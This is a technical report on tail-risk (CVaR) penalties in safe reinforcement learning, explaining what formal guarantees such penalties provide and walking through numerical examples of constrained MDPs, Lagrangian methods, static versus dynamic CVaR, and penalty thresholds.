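# Tail-risk penalties in safe reinforcement learning: what they guarantee and what benchmark results show

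## What is a tail-risk penalty, and what counts as a formal guarantee?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a walking robot, joint angles and speed), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions or probabilities of actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

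In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost is a non-negative number that measures harm, and the task designer decides what incurs it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses two typical kinds of simulated task. In one, a navigating robot incurs one unit of cost for each type of violation it commits at a step. In the other, a running robot incurs one unit at each step where it exceeds a speed limit. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps and the budget is 25 units per episode, so a running robot that uses its whole budget exceeds the speed limit on 25 steps.

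The cost of a policy varies from one episode to the next because starting positions, obstacles and often the policy's own choices are random. A tail-risk penalty is a term that designers subtract from the training objective to discourage the rare, very costly episodes, which form the tail of the cost distribution. A formal guarantee is a statement, proved from listed assumptions, that bounds the cost or the probability of a violation. Most methods that use a tail-risk penalty have no formal guarantee.

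### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Write R for the return of an episode, C for its cost and d for the budget. The problem is then:

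maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E is the average over everything random. This mean-cost constraint limits the average cost over many episodes, but the cost of any single episode can still exceed d.

Papers differ in how they add up costs, so their budgets are often not comparable. Much of the theory discounts costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start. Tetteh and Fleming train with discounted costs but evaluate with undiscounted totals. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) states the budget for its experiments as a rate per step.

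For a small problem with known dynamics, linear programming solves the constrained problem exactly. Robots with continuous states and neural-network policies are out of its reach, and there the common approach is the Lagrangian objective, which folds the constraint into the thing to maximise:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The number λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. For a fixed λ this amounts, as Kushwaha and colleagues show, to ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc at each step, where r is the original reward and c the cost. Training then alternates between two moves. It improves the policy for the current λ, and it adjusts λ by the rule

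λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

with a small step size η. Suppose η = 0.01 and d = 25. A batch of episodes that averages 35 raises λ by 0.1, and a later batch that averages 20 lowers it by 0.05. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

λ tends to oscillate during training. It accumulates past errors, so it keeps rising for as long as cost exceeds the budget, and by the time cost comes down λ is too high. If training stops at an arbitrary moment, the policy may therefore be over budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attributed violations during training to these oscillations and added two terms to the update, one that reacts to the current error and one that reacts to its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by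 ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to damp the same oscillations.

Training also requires an estimate of which actions lead to cost later on, which the cost critic provides. This neural network takes a state, or a state and an action, and predicts the average discounted cost from there onward. It learns by comparing its prediction with the cost the agent just incurred plus a prediction for the next state, so each estimate depends on another estimate. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, describes a standard Lagrangian method that uses the critic twice. The policy minimises −Q_r + λQ_c, where Q_r and Q_c are the predicted future reward and cost, and the multiplier λ responds to the gap between Q_c and d. A critic that underestimates cost therefore makes the policy too risky and also lowers the multiplier that should restrain it. Hou and colleagues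 avoid the second error by updating λ from the cost they measure in each batch.

Even a perfect critic of this type predicts an average. The multiplier also responds only to the gap between mean cost and budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with equal mean costs produce the same gap, however different their worst episodes are. They add that with neural networks, the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that even the mean constraint is met.

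### Measuring the tail

Tetteh and Fleming give an example with a cost budget of d = 25. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

Two quantities from finance describe such a tail. Value at risk, or VaR, at tail share q is the smallest cost level that no more than a share q of episodes exceeds. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at tail share q is the average cost of the worst share q of episodes. In symbols:

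CVaR_q(C) = (1/q) × ∫ VaR_u(C) du, with u running from 0 to q

In the example, VaR is 100 for every share below 0.1, because more than that share of episodes have costs above any level lower than 100. CVaR at q = 0.1 is therefore also 100. With 100 test episodes, one averages the ten highest costs.

VaR at exactly q = 0.1 is 0, because exactly a tenth of the episodes have a cost above zero. VaR can therefore be zero no matter how bad the episodes beyond it are, which is a large part of why researchers prefer CVaR. A popular shortcut for computing CVaR, taking the mean of all costs at or above VaR, is correct for continuous distributions, but here it would average over every episode and wrongly return 10.

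The choice of q also matters. At q = 0.2, the worst fifth of episodes contains ten costly and ten cost-free ones, and CVaR falls to 50. At q = 0.5, CVaR is 20 and the same policy passes. The value of q is easy to misread because papers use different notation. Tetteh and Fleming write the size of the bad share, 0.1, while Hou and colleagues write the complement, so their "CVaR@95" means q = 0.05.

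Tail-risk penalties fall into three families. Some methods run the policy, select the fraction q of episodes with the highest cost, and make the actions that led to them less likely. Their updates become noisier as q shrinks, because fewer episodes contribute to them. Other methods train a critic to predict the cost distribution, as quantiles or as a mean and variance, and penalise the policy based on the upper end of that distribution. A third group, which includes the method of Hou and colleagues, trains several cost critics and penalises actions on which their predictions disagree.

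None of these is automatically a penalty on the CVaR of episode cost. A distributional critic estimates the distribution of discounted future cost from one state and action, whereas testing adds up undiscounted cost over whole episodes. Tetteh and Fleming warn that the two are related but not interchangeable. Critic disagreement is even less closely related to the CVaR of episode cost, because it measures the spread of several estimates of average cost rather than the spread of outcomes.

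### Kinds of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers claims of very different strength, often because they bound the probabilities of different events. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven ways to write the constraint alone.

The strongest guarantee is that no violation ever happens. It can apply to every step, as with a robot's torque limit, where a single excess may wreck the motor, or to the total cost of every episode. A weaker guarantee bounds the probability of a violation, either per time step, as in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), or per episode, as in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026). The unit matters because an episode of 1,000 independent steps, each safe with probability 0.999, is free of violations only about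 37% of the time.

A bound on average cost is weaker still. The table shows how these guarantees, and a limit on CVaR, apply to the policy with 90 zero-cost episodes and 10 costly ones. A violation is an episode with a cost above 25.

| Promise | In symbols | The 90/10 policy at d = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No violation ever | P(C > d) = 0 | Fails |
| Bounded probability of violation | P(C > d) ≤ δ | Holds for δ = 0.1, fails for any smaller δ |
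| Bounded average cost | E[C] ≤ d | Holds, at 10 |
| Bounded CVaR at q = 0.1 | CVaR ≤ d | Fails, at 100 |

Brunke and colleagues sort safety into three levels: constraint satisfaction is guaranteed, holds with probability p, or is merely encouraged. They put both penalty terms and limits on expected cost in the lowest level. This is reasonable for one robot on one run, since a limit on the average guarantees very little about that run. But proved bounds on average cost should be kept separate from penalties with no proof behind them, because only the bounds are formal guarantees, though modest ones.

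A limit on expected cost can sometimes also limit the probability of a violation. If the cost is 1 at each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the expected-cost and probability formulations. If the expected number is proved to be at most 0.01, the chance of any violation is at most 1%. If it is only proved to be at most 25, the bound is vacuous, because no probability exceeds 1. The usual benchmark budgets also give vacuous bounds, at least where the aim is to avoid unsafe steps altogether.

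Any of these guarantees can also come with a stated statistical confidence, which adds a second probability. In the claim "with 95% confidence, at most one episode in 100 exceeds the budget", the one in 100 limits how often the robot exceeds the budget. The 95% means there was at most a 5% chance of collecting episodes so untypical that the procedure would certify something false. Proofs about learned policies nearly always need this second probability, because the learner sees only samples.

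A safety guarantee can apply during training, after training, or both, and neither kind implies the other. Safety during training matters if the agent learns on real hardware or among people, but hardly at all if it learns in a simulator, while safety after training matters wherever someone deploys the policy. Wachi and colleagues record the two separately for each algorithm they survey. Their survey has 18 entries for methods that learn by interaction under a mean-cost constraint. Twelve have no safety guarantee of either kind, including the standard baselines constrained policy optimization (CPO), PPO-Lagrangian and the method of Stooke and colleagues. Five have a guarantee only after convergence, and one has both.

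A guarantee that holds "after convergence" is conditional, because real training runs stop when the computing budget is spent, which may be before the policy converges. The same survey also lists three methods that are safe during training, because they learn from recorded data and cannot hurt anyone while they learn, but have no guarantee afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is stricter and uses "provably safe" only for approaches that offer hard guarantees both during and after training.

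### Premises, and the word "heuristic"

Brunke and colleagues remark that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. This applies to theorems about training, to shields, which check each action before execution, and to verification, which proves properties of a policy in a given model. A guarantee always has the form "if these premises hold, then this bound holds", so a reader who doesn't know the premises learns little from the bound.

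The theorem of Mestres and colleagues shows how much the first half can contain. It concerns a training method that changes the policy in small steps, each chosen to keep a safety constraint satisfied. The constraint can be an average cost or a probability of staying safe for a whole episode. If the starting policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ the constraint value stays below a small margin at every one of K updates. Here δ̄ is the chance of failure that the designer allows for a single update. The premises include:

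- a constraint whose gradient does not change too abruptly as the policy changes;
- step sizes below a threshold that depends on that smoothness;
- an update problem that has a solution every time;
- cost and gradient estimates with bounded size and bounded bias;
- enough fresh episodes per update, a number that grows with the count of the policy's parameters.

The conclusion also needs careful reading, because more episodes shrink only part of the margin, and the part due to biased estimates remains. The lower bound on the probability that the guarantee holds also falls with each update. With δ̄ = 0.001, it is 90% after a hundred updates and zero after a thousand.

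Mestres and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot and a small drone with a practical version of the method, and in their simulations it violated the constraints far less often than an unconstrained learner. These results are evidence for the practical version, but not for the theorem's bound. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions on step size and number of episodes, and that they have no tight figures for the bias. They also replaced the constraint on the probability of a violation with one on accumulated cost, because the probability constraint tended to stall learning. The algorithm they tested was therefore closely related to the one the theorem covers, but not the same. Such gaps are quite normal in the field, which is why it matters whether a guarantee's premises held in the system that was tested.

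This report calls a method heuristic if no proof connects it to a bound on cost or on violations. Heuristic methods may still be safer in practice than methods with theorems, particularly where the theorem is vacuous or its premises fail. A method with proofs is still heuristic if none of them bounds cost or violations. For example, Hou and colleagues prove several propositions about their disagreement penalty, including that it equals a fixed constant times the spread of the critics' predictions. These propositions describe only the formula, and they write plainly that the penalty "provides no safety guarantee". If a designer adds a shield to a policy trained with such a penalty, the combined system may carry a guarantee, but the proof will rest on the shield and would also hold for a policy trained without the penalty.

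## If a limit on tail risk really held, what would it guarantee?

Suppose that a policy's true CVaR at tail share q is at most d. Testers can't confirm this exactly for a trained neural-network policy, because they can only estimate its CVaR from episodes, with some error. No tail-risk penalty ensures the bound by itself either, so whatever follows from it is the most that a penalty on CVaR could guarantee if it worked perfectly.

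### From a CVaR limit to probabilities

If a CVaR limit holds, the average cost of the worst share q of episodes is at most d. Fewer than a share q of episodes can then have a cost above d. If a share q or more did, the worst share q would consist entirely of such episodes, and its average would exceed d. The limit also keeps the mean cost of all episodes at or below d, because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least as high as the overall mean.

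It also bounds the probability of much larger costs. Take a cost level t above d, and let p be the share of episodes that cost at least t. These episodes all belong to the worst share q. Even if every other episode in that share cost nothing, its average would be at least p·t/q. Since the average is at most d,

P(C ≥ t) ≤ q·d/t for every t > d

Markov's inequality gives the corresponding bound when only the mean is limited. If a fraction p of episodes have a cost of at least t, they contribute at least p·t to the mean, so a mean of at most d gives P(C ≥ t) ≤ d/t. The CVaR limit tightens this bound by a factor of q, to qd/t. With q = 0.1, d = 25 and t = 250, it allows at most 1% of episodes to have a cost of 250 or more, while the mean-cost constraint allows 10%. The 1% bound can't be improved without further information, because a policy with a cost of 250 in 1% of episodes and zero in the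 rest has a CVaR of exactly 25.

A designer could get the same 1% guarantee from an ordinary mean-cost constraint by cutting the budget to q·d, here 2.5. This stricter constraint also implies the CVaR limit, because the worst tenth of episodes cannot contribute more to the mean than all episodes do. The CVaR limit allows more routine cost. For example, a policy that costs exactly 25 in every episode satisfies it but fails a mean budget of 2.5. If routine cost has no use, the tighter mean budget gives the same protection against the tail with simpler theory.

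The limit allows disasters if they are rare enough. Suppose that one episode in 10,000 has a cost of 25,000 and all the others have a cost of zero. The worst tenth contains 1,000 episodes with a total cost of 25,000, an average of 25, so the policy meets the limit. It would fail with a smaller q (at q = 0.001 the CVaR is 2,500), but any fixed q still allows a disaster of any size if it is rare enough. Only a ceiling on episode cost bounds the damage. The running robot of the previous section cannot exceed a cost of 1,000 per episode, yet the same CVaR limit allows it to break the speed limit at every step in one episode out of 400.

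The limit does not bound the probability that an episode's cost reaches a threshold below d, since every episode could cost exactly d. A designer who counts each violation as one unit of cost and wants none must therefore set d below 1. The bound is then P(C ≥ 1) ≤ q·d, so q = 0.1 and d = 0.01 would allow at most one episode in 1,000 to contain a violation. These bounds apply only to the distribution of episodes for which the CVaR limit holds, so they no longer apply if the robot moves to a different building.

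### Why an episode's tail does not split into steps

Reinforcement learning usually works backwards from the end of an episode. The average cost of an episode is the cost so far plus the average cost still to come, and the agent's next action can't change the cost so far. The agent can therefore ignore the past and compare actions by their future cost alone, which it can't do when it uses CVaR instead of the average.

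A two-step example shows why. In the first step, a gust of wind costs the robot 30 units in a tenth of episodes and nothing in the others. Either way, the robot ends up in the same position, where it must choose between two routes. The careful route always costs 10. The quick route costs nothing four times out of five and 40 otherwise, so it averages 8. These are the four possible rules and the CVaR of the whole episode at q = 0.1:

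| Route after no gust | Route after a gust | CVaR at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 40 |
| Quick | Careful | 40 |
| Quick | Quick | 46 |
| Careful | Quick | 38 |

The best rule depends on how much cost the gust added. After a gust, the episode is already among the worst tenth, where only the average matters, so the quick route is better. Without a gust, the careful route keeps the episode out of the worst tenth. A policy that sees only the position cannot do better than 40, even if it chooses at random, so it fails to meet a budget of 39. A policy that also remembers whether there was a gust can meet that budget.

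An agent that recomputed CVaR at the second step would compare 10 for the careful route with 40 for the quick one, and would always take the careful route. This comparison uses the wrong tail, because the worst tenth of outcomes from one state are rarely the same as the outcomes from that state that fall in the worst tenth of all episodes.

Researchers call the CVaR of the whole episode static CVaR. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) contrasts it with dynamic risk, which applies the risk measure at each stage to the risk of the stages that follow. Lim and Malik (2022) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that dynamic CVaR can be too conservative in some problems and too optimistic in others.

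The case where dynamic CVaR is lower than static CVaR matters more for safety. Suppose half of all episodes pass through a state from which the cost is always 50. The other half pass through a state from which the cost is 100 with probability 0.05 and zero otherwise. At q = 0.1, the CVaR from either state is 50, so the dynamic CVaR is 50. But the worst tenth of all episodes consists of the 2.5% that cost 100 and another 7.5% that cost 50, so the static CVaR is 62.5. A proved limit on dynamic CVaR is therefore not a limit on static CVaR, and the probability bounds above do not follow from it.

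Some methods instead average the CVaR over states, which can understate the risk but never overstate it. The policy from the previous section had 90 episodes with zero cost and 10 with a cost of 100. If the starting position alone determines which kind occurs, the CVaR from each start is either 0 or 100, and its average over starts is 10, the same as the mean cost. The true CVaR at q = 0.1 is 100. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, suspect this error in WCSAC-Dist, a method that earned the highest rewards in their simulated navigation tasks but exceeded the cost limit.

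Lim and Malik found a related fault in distributional methods, which learn the whole distribution of future returns for each state and action. To make these methods cautious, researchers usually have them pick the action with the best CVaR in each state. They proved that this rule can converge to neither the static nor the dynamic optimum, even when the best policy needs no memory.

The following example restates one of their counterexamples in costs, with new numbers. A robot reaches a difficult spot in 20% of episodes and otherwise finishes at no cost. At the spot, it can accept a guaranteed cost of 60 or take a gamble that costs 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The CVaR at q = 0.1 from the spot is 60 for the guaranteed cost and 100 for the gamble, so the rule selects the guaranteed cost. Over whole episodes, however, the gamble has the lower CVaR. It goes wrong in only 4%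 of all episodes, so its CVaR is 40, while that of the guaranteed cost is still 60. If the budget were 50, the seemingly cautious choice would exceed it.

### Carrying the cost so far in the state

The standard remedy uses a different formula for CVaR, which Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, give in its version for returns. For costs it reads:

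CVaR_q(C) = min over b of { b + (1/q) × E[max(C − b, 0)] }

The agent chooses b, an allowance for cost, before the episode. Its penalty is b plus 1/q times the average amount by which cost exceeds b. For a fixed b, the second term is an ordinary average, so ordinary methods can minimise it if they know how much of the allowance is left.

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott therefore added the remaining allowance to the state. The allowance starts at b and falls by the cost of each step, and the agent receives a penalty if it is negative at the end. The best policy needs only the current state and the remaining allowance, not the full history. Wang and colleagues proved the finite-episode version of this result. The agent solves the enlarged problem for each b and then picks the best b. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey, traces the general technique of enlarging the state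 to a 1977 paper.

In the gust example with b = 30, the whole allowance is left if there is no gust. The careful route is then better because it stays within the allowance, while the quick route exceeds it by 10 one time in five. After a gust, no allowance is left, and the quick route is better because it exceeds the allowance by 8 on average, compared with 10 for the careful route. Choosing the better route in each case gives an average excess of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 over all episodes, so the formula gives 30 + 0.8/0.1 = 38, the best value in the table.

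Adding the remaining allowance to the state makes learning harder. The allowance is a continuous number, so even a problem with ten states now has infinitely many. Lim and Malik note that a learner may have to experience the same transition many times, once for each level of the allowance. The penalty also arrives only at the end of the episode, so it is hard to tell which earlier action caused it. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) addresses this delay by reformulating the problem to spread the signal over the episode.

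Lim and Malik's remedy keeps one distribution per state and action, and tracks the allowance only when choosing actions. They showed that, under conditions on the problem, the distribution of the best policy is a fixed point of their update, meaning the update leaves it unchanged. They left open whether the update reaches that fixed point from any starting estimate.

### A shortcut that fails

For several years, it looked more practical to add the current tail share to the state instead of the remaining allowance, because the tail share always lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to divide into a grid. At each step, an imaginary adversary spreads the bad luck over the possible next states, which changes the tail share. A 2015 recursion of this kind became the basis for many later algorithms, with proofs that it finds the best policy if the grid is fine enough.

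*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that those proofs are wrong and that no grid, however fine, fixes the error. The recursion computes the CVaR of a fixed policy correctly. When it also optimises the policy, it lets the policy choose an action after the adversary has distributed the bad luck, whereas a real policy must commit to an action in each state beforehand.

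Their counterexample has a single step, and subtracting its rewards from 100 turns them into costs. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states. One state always costs 90. In the other, the agent chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. At q = 0.5, the certain cost gives a CVaR of 100 and the gamble gives 114, so the lowest achievable CVaR is 100. The recursion gives 96. With a budget of 98, it would classify the problem as solvable, although no policy can meet the limit.

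In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), Godbout and Durand traced the error to the policies that the recursion returns. When such a policy depends on the tail share, its computed value can be better than its true CVaR. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every initial tail share, and they advised training a separate policy for the one tail share that matters.

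VaR does not have this difficulty. Hau and colleagues proved that a recursion over tail shares does find the best policy for VaR, and *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) gives another way to find it, by adding the remaining goal to the state. A designer who only wants to limit the share of episodes above d can use such methods, but they do not limit how far above d those episodes go.

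### Which algorithms have proofs

A proof about static CVaR may show that training converges, that it converges to the best policy, or that it gets close to the best policy within a known number of episodes. Most of the strong results are for tabular problems, where there are finitely many states and actions and the learner keeps a separate entry for each state-action pair.

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) maximise performance while limiting either the CVaR of accumulated cost or the probability that this cost exceeds a set level. Their algorithms adjust the policy and a multiplier together, as in the Lagrangian method for mean cost. According to Kim and colleagues, this work and later methods for CVaR constraints guarantee only local convergence. Training may therefore settle on a policy that no small change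 improves, even though a much better one exists.

Kim and colleagues claim the first proof of convergence to an optimum for constraints of this type. Their method covers spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages over the cost distribution whose weights never decrease as outcomes get worse. CVaR is the special case that weights the worst share q of outcomes equally and ignores the rest. The method's inner level finds a good policy for each setting of an auxiliary variable, which for CVaR corresponds to the allowance b. Its outer level learns which setting leads to the highest return within the limits.

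The proof for the inner level requires a finite set of enlarged states, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. The outer level also needs a finite set of settings to search. A robot with continuous states does not meet these requirements, and Kim and colleagues list the restriction to tabular problems as a limitation. In their robot experiments, they used neural networks and removed the accumulated cost from the state for a fair comparison with other methods. At q = 0.25, this version had the highest return among the methods that stayed within the limits, but the theorem does not cover it.

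Other proofs bound the regret, which is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the learner uses, summed over all K training episodes. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proved the first such bounds for a class of objectives that includes CVaR. Wang and colleagues tightened them with the algorithm CVaR-UCBVI, which estimates transition probabilities from counts of where each action has led and plans with the remaining allowance included in the state. It also rates rarely tried actions higher than the data suggest, so that the learner tries them.

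Wang and colleagues proved that, with S states, A actions and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every algorithm has regret of at least the order of √(SAK/q) on some problems. In the worst case, the average gap per episode therefore shrinks no faster than √(SA/(qK)), so a tail share ten times smaller requires about ten times as many episodes for the same gap. Their proof that their own algorithm matches this rate assumed that every policy's returns have a continuous distribution with a density above some minimum, which is false when returns are whole-number violation counts. Chen (2026) proved in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* that the same algorithm attains the rate without this assumption.

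Chen's theorem also has explicit constants, which show how far such a guarantee is from practical use. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the regret over K episodes can never exceed K. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, with q = 0.1 and a 5% chance that the bound fails, Chen's bound falls below K only after roughly three trillion episodes. Until then, it adds nothing to the limit of K. The algorithm may learn far sooner, because the bound covers the worst case and its constants are larger than they need to be, but the theorem does not prove that it will.

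Regret bounds also don't guarantee that the learner stays within a safety budget, because they compare it with the best achievable CVaR, which may itself be over budget. Both Chen and Wang and colleagues assume that the learner already knows how rewards are distributed in each state and has to learn only the transitions.

Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* studies how much data a learner needs under static risk measures, again with accumulated cost included in the state. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* uses the same enlarged state when rewards come from human feedback that may be partly corrupted.

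*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses convergence for the CVaR of the cost of a single step in the long run. This cannot replace the CVaR of an episode's total cost. Suppose one running robot breaks the speed limit on 25 of the 1,000 steps in every episode, while another breaks it on all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40 and never otherwise. At q = 0.1, both robots have a CVaR per step of 0.25, but the CVaR per episode is 25 for the first and 250 for the second.

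## Can a large enough penalty force a policy to be safe?

In theory, a large enough penalty can force a policy to be safe if training finds a policy that is exactly optimal for the penalised objective. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. The risky route earns 10 and crashes with probability 0.01, while the safe route earns 8 and never crashes. The designer subtracts a penalty P for every crash. The risky route is then worth 10 − 0.01P on average, which is less than 8 for any P above 200. Above 200, the optimal policy always takes the safe route, and raising the penalty further does not change that policy.

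The threshold is the difference in reward divided by the difference in crash probability. If the risky route crashes with probability 0.0001, the threshold is 2/0.0001 = 20,000. To guarantee the safe route, the designer therefore needs a lower bound on the crash risk, which is usually unknown. Such a bound is hard to get from test runs, because a robot on this route completes 1,000 runs without a crash about 90% of the time.

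A designer who can accept a small crash probability can choose the penalty using a bound on rewards, without a bound on risk. An optimal policy takes an extra risk only if the extra reward outweighs the added expected penalty. If no policy earns more than G above the safest one and the crash penalty is P, an optimal policy's crash probability exceeds the lowest achievable probability by at most G/P. Here G is 2, so a penalty of 20,000 keeps the optimal policy's crash probability at or below 0.0001, whatever the true risk of the risky route. This formal guarantee covers only optimal policies.

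### When failure is avoidable with certainty

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in systems without randomness, there is a finite penalty threshold above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever that is possible. It is possible in any state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In the remaining states, failure is already inevitable. For example, a robot that has driven off a shelf has not yet hit the ground, but no action can save it. The proof's main assumption is that once failure is inevitable, it happens within some fixed number of steps, T. Above the threshold, an optimal policy also collects as much reward as any policy that never fails.

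The proof compares the value of a doomed state with the value of a state where failure is avoidable. From a doomed state, the agent can earn at most the maximum reward at each step until it fails, when it incurs a discounted penalty of at least γ^T × P. From a state where failure is avoidable, the agent can earn at least some fixed amount without ever incurring the penalty. Raising P lowers the value of doomed states without limit but doesn't change that fixed amount, so if P is large enough, no optimal policy enters a doomed state.

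The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure, T, because it contains the factor 1/γ^T. At γ = 0.9, this factor is about 3 for ten steps and 194 for fifty. The threshold also depends on how the reward is designed. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor leave radio range. Any penalty above zero was enough when they rewarded only arrival at the target point in its orbit. When they instead rewarded every position near the target, regardless of speed, the satellite could earn rewards on its way to a failure, and the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for one step.

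Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to systems with random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure under any disturbance. If no policy can, they expect penalties to harm performance and suggest limiting risk instead.

### When outcomes are random

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty for problems with random outcomes, in which each episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible. That is a weaker property than the word suggests, because if every policy crashes in half of its runs, every policy is safe in this sense. Their theorem shows that optimal policies are safe if the reward for an unsafe ending is below the "Minmax penalty":

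min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max) × N/κ }

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step, and N is the largest average number of steps any policy needs to finish. κ measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, there is a starting state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and κ is the smallest such difference across all pairs.

In the two-route example, rewards lie between 8 and 10, each run counts as one step and κ is 0.01, so the formula gives −200. The exact threshold is −190, because the reward for a crash replaces the 10 in this scheme. A crash reward of −195 is therefore enough to make the safe route optimal, which contradicts the theorem's converse that any reward above the Minmax penalty makes optimal policies unsafe. The formula also fails if there are two crash-free routes, because κ is then zero.

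Calculating κ requires knowing the crash probability of every policy. The practical algorithm avoids this by setting κ to 1, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues justify only for environments without randomness. It sets the reward for a crash to the lowest value estimate so far minus the highest. They expect this penalty to grow in random environments, because accidental crashes lower the value estimates. In the two-route example, however, accurate estimates would stay between 0 and 10, so the crash reward would stay at −10. The risky route would then average 9.8 and remain the better choice.

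The main experiment used a navigation task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated safety tasks. A robot drives to a goal among obstacles, and the task was modified so that any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. The experiment compared TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, with the learned penalty added against plain TRPO, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, and CPO, with ten training runs each. The Lagrangian version and CPO had a cost limit of zero. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns, while the other three methods learned to collect reward quickly in short episodes that were likely to end in a collision. This is evidence that the algorithm works well on such a task, but it does not test the theorem, which covers exactly optimal policies and a penalty computed from the true κ.

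Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, penalise predicted risk, so that the agent receives a warning before it fails. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state, and subtract λ times that probability from the reward at each step. They then choose λ so that even the best-paid episode that ends in failure scores less than the worst-paid safe episode of the same length. This gives the lower bound

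λ > (1 − γ^H)(r_max − r_min) / (η × γ^T × (1 − γ^(H−T)))

H is the number of steps until failure, η is the level of predicted risk that counts as dangerous, and T is now the number of steps before the prediction reaches η. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and an initial risk of zero, the bound is about 18 for a failure after 100 steps and about 15,000 for a failure after 1,000 steps.

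To calculate T, Zhang and Guo assume that predicted risk rises in a straight line during every episode that ends in failure, which doesn't fit a sudden crash. On the risky route, a perfect classifier would predict 0.01 right up to the crash, so the prediction would never reach η and λ would again have to exceed 200. The classifier also has to learn from unsafe states that the designer has listed or the robot has already reached. In tests on four simulated robots, with three training runs each, the method earned higher returns and had fewer violations than two other penalty methods, but violations still occurred during training.

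### When some risk is allowed

A mean-cost constraint allows some violations, which changes what a penalty can do. Suppose the delivery robot may crash in at most 0.5% of its runs. The best policy tosses a fair coin before each run to choose the route. It crashes with probability 0.5% and earns 9 on average.

No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty below 200, the robot always takes the risky route and crashes twice as often as allowed, while with a penalty above 200, it always takes the safe route and gives up one unit of reward. At exactly 200, both routes are worth 8, so every mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the risky route. Massiani and colleagues give an example with the same structure and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

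This may seem to contradict strong duality, the main theoretical argument for Lagrangian methods. Each multiplier λ gives a maximum value of E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) over all policies. This maximum is never lower than the best return within the budget, because a policy within the budget has E[C] − d ≤ 0, so the second term doesn't reduce its value. Strong duality means that the smallest of these maxima over all λ equals the best return within the budget.

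With a cost of 1 per crash and d = 0.005, the risky route has the value 10 − 0.005λ and the safe route 8 + 0.005λ. The higher of the two is smallest at λ = 200, where both equal 9, the return of the coin-tossing policy. Duality therefore gives the right return and multiplier, but an agent that maximises the objective at this multiplier has no reason to prefer a fair coin toss to any other way of choosing between the routes.

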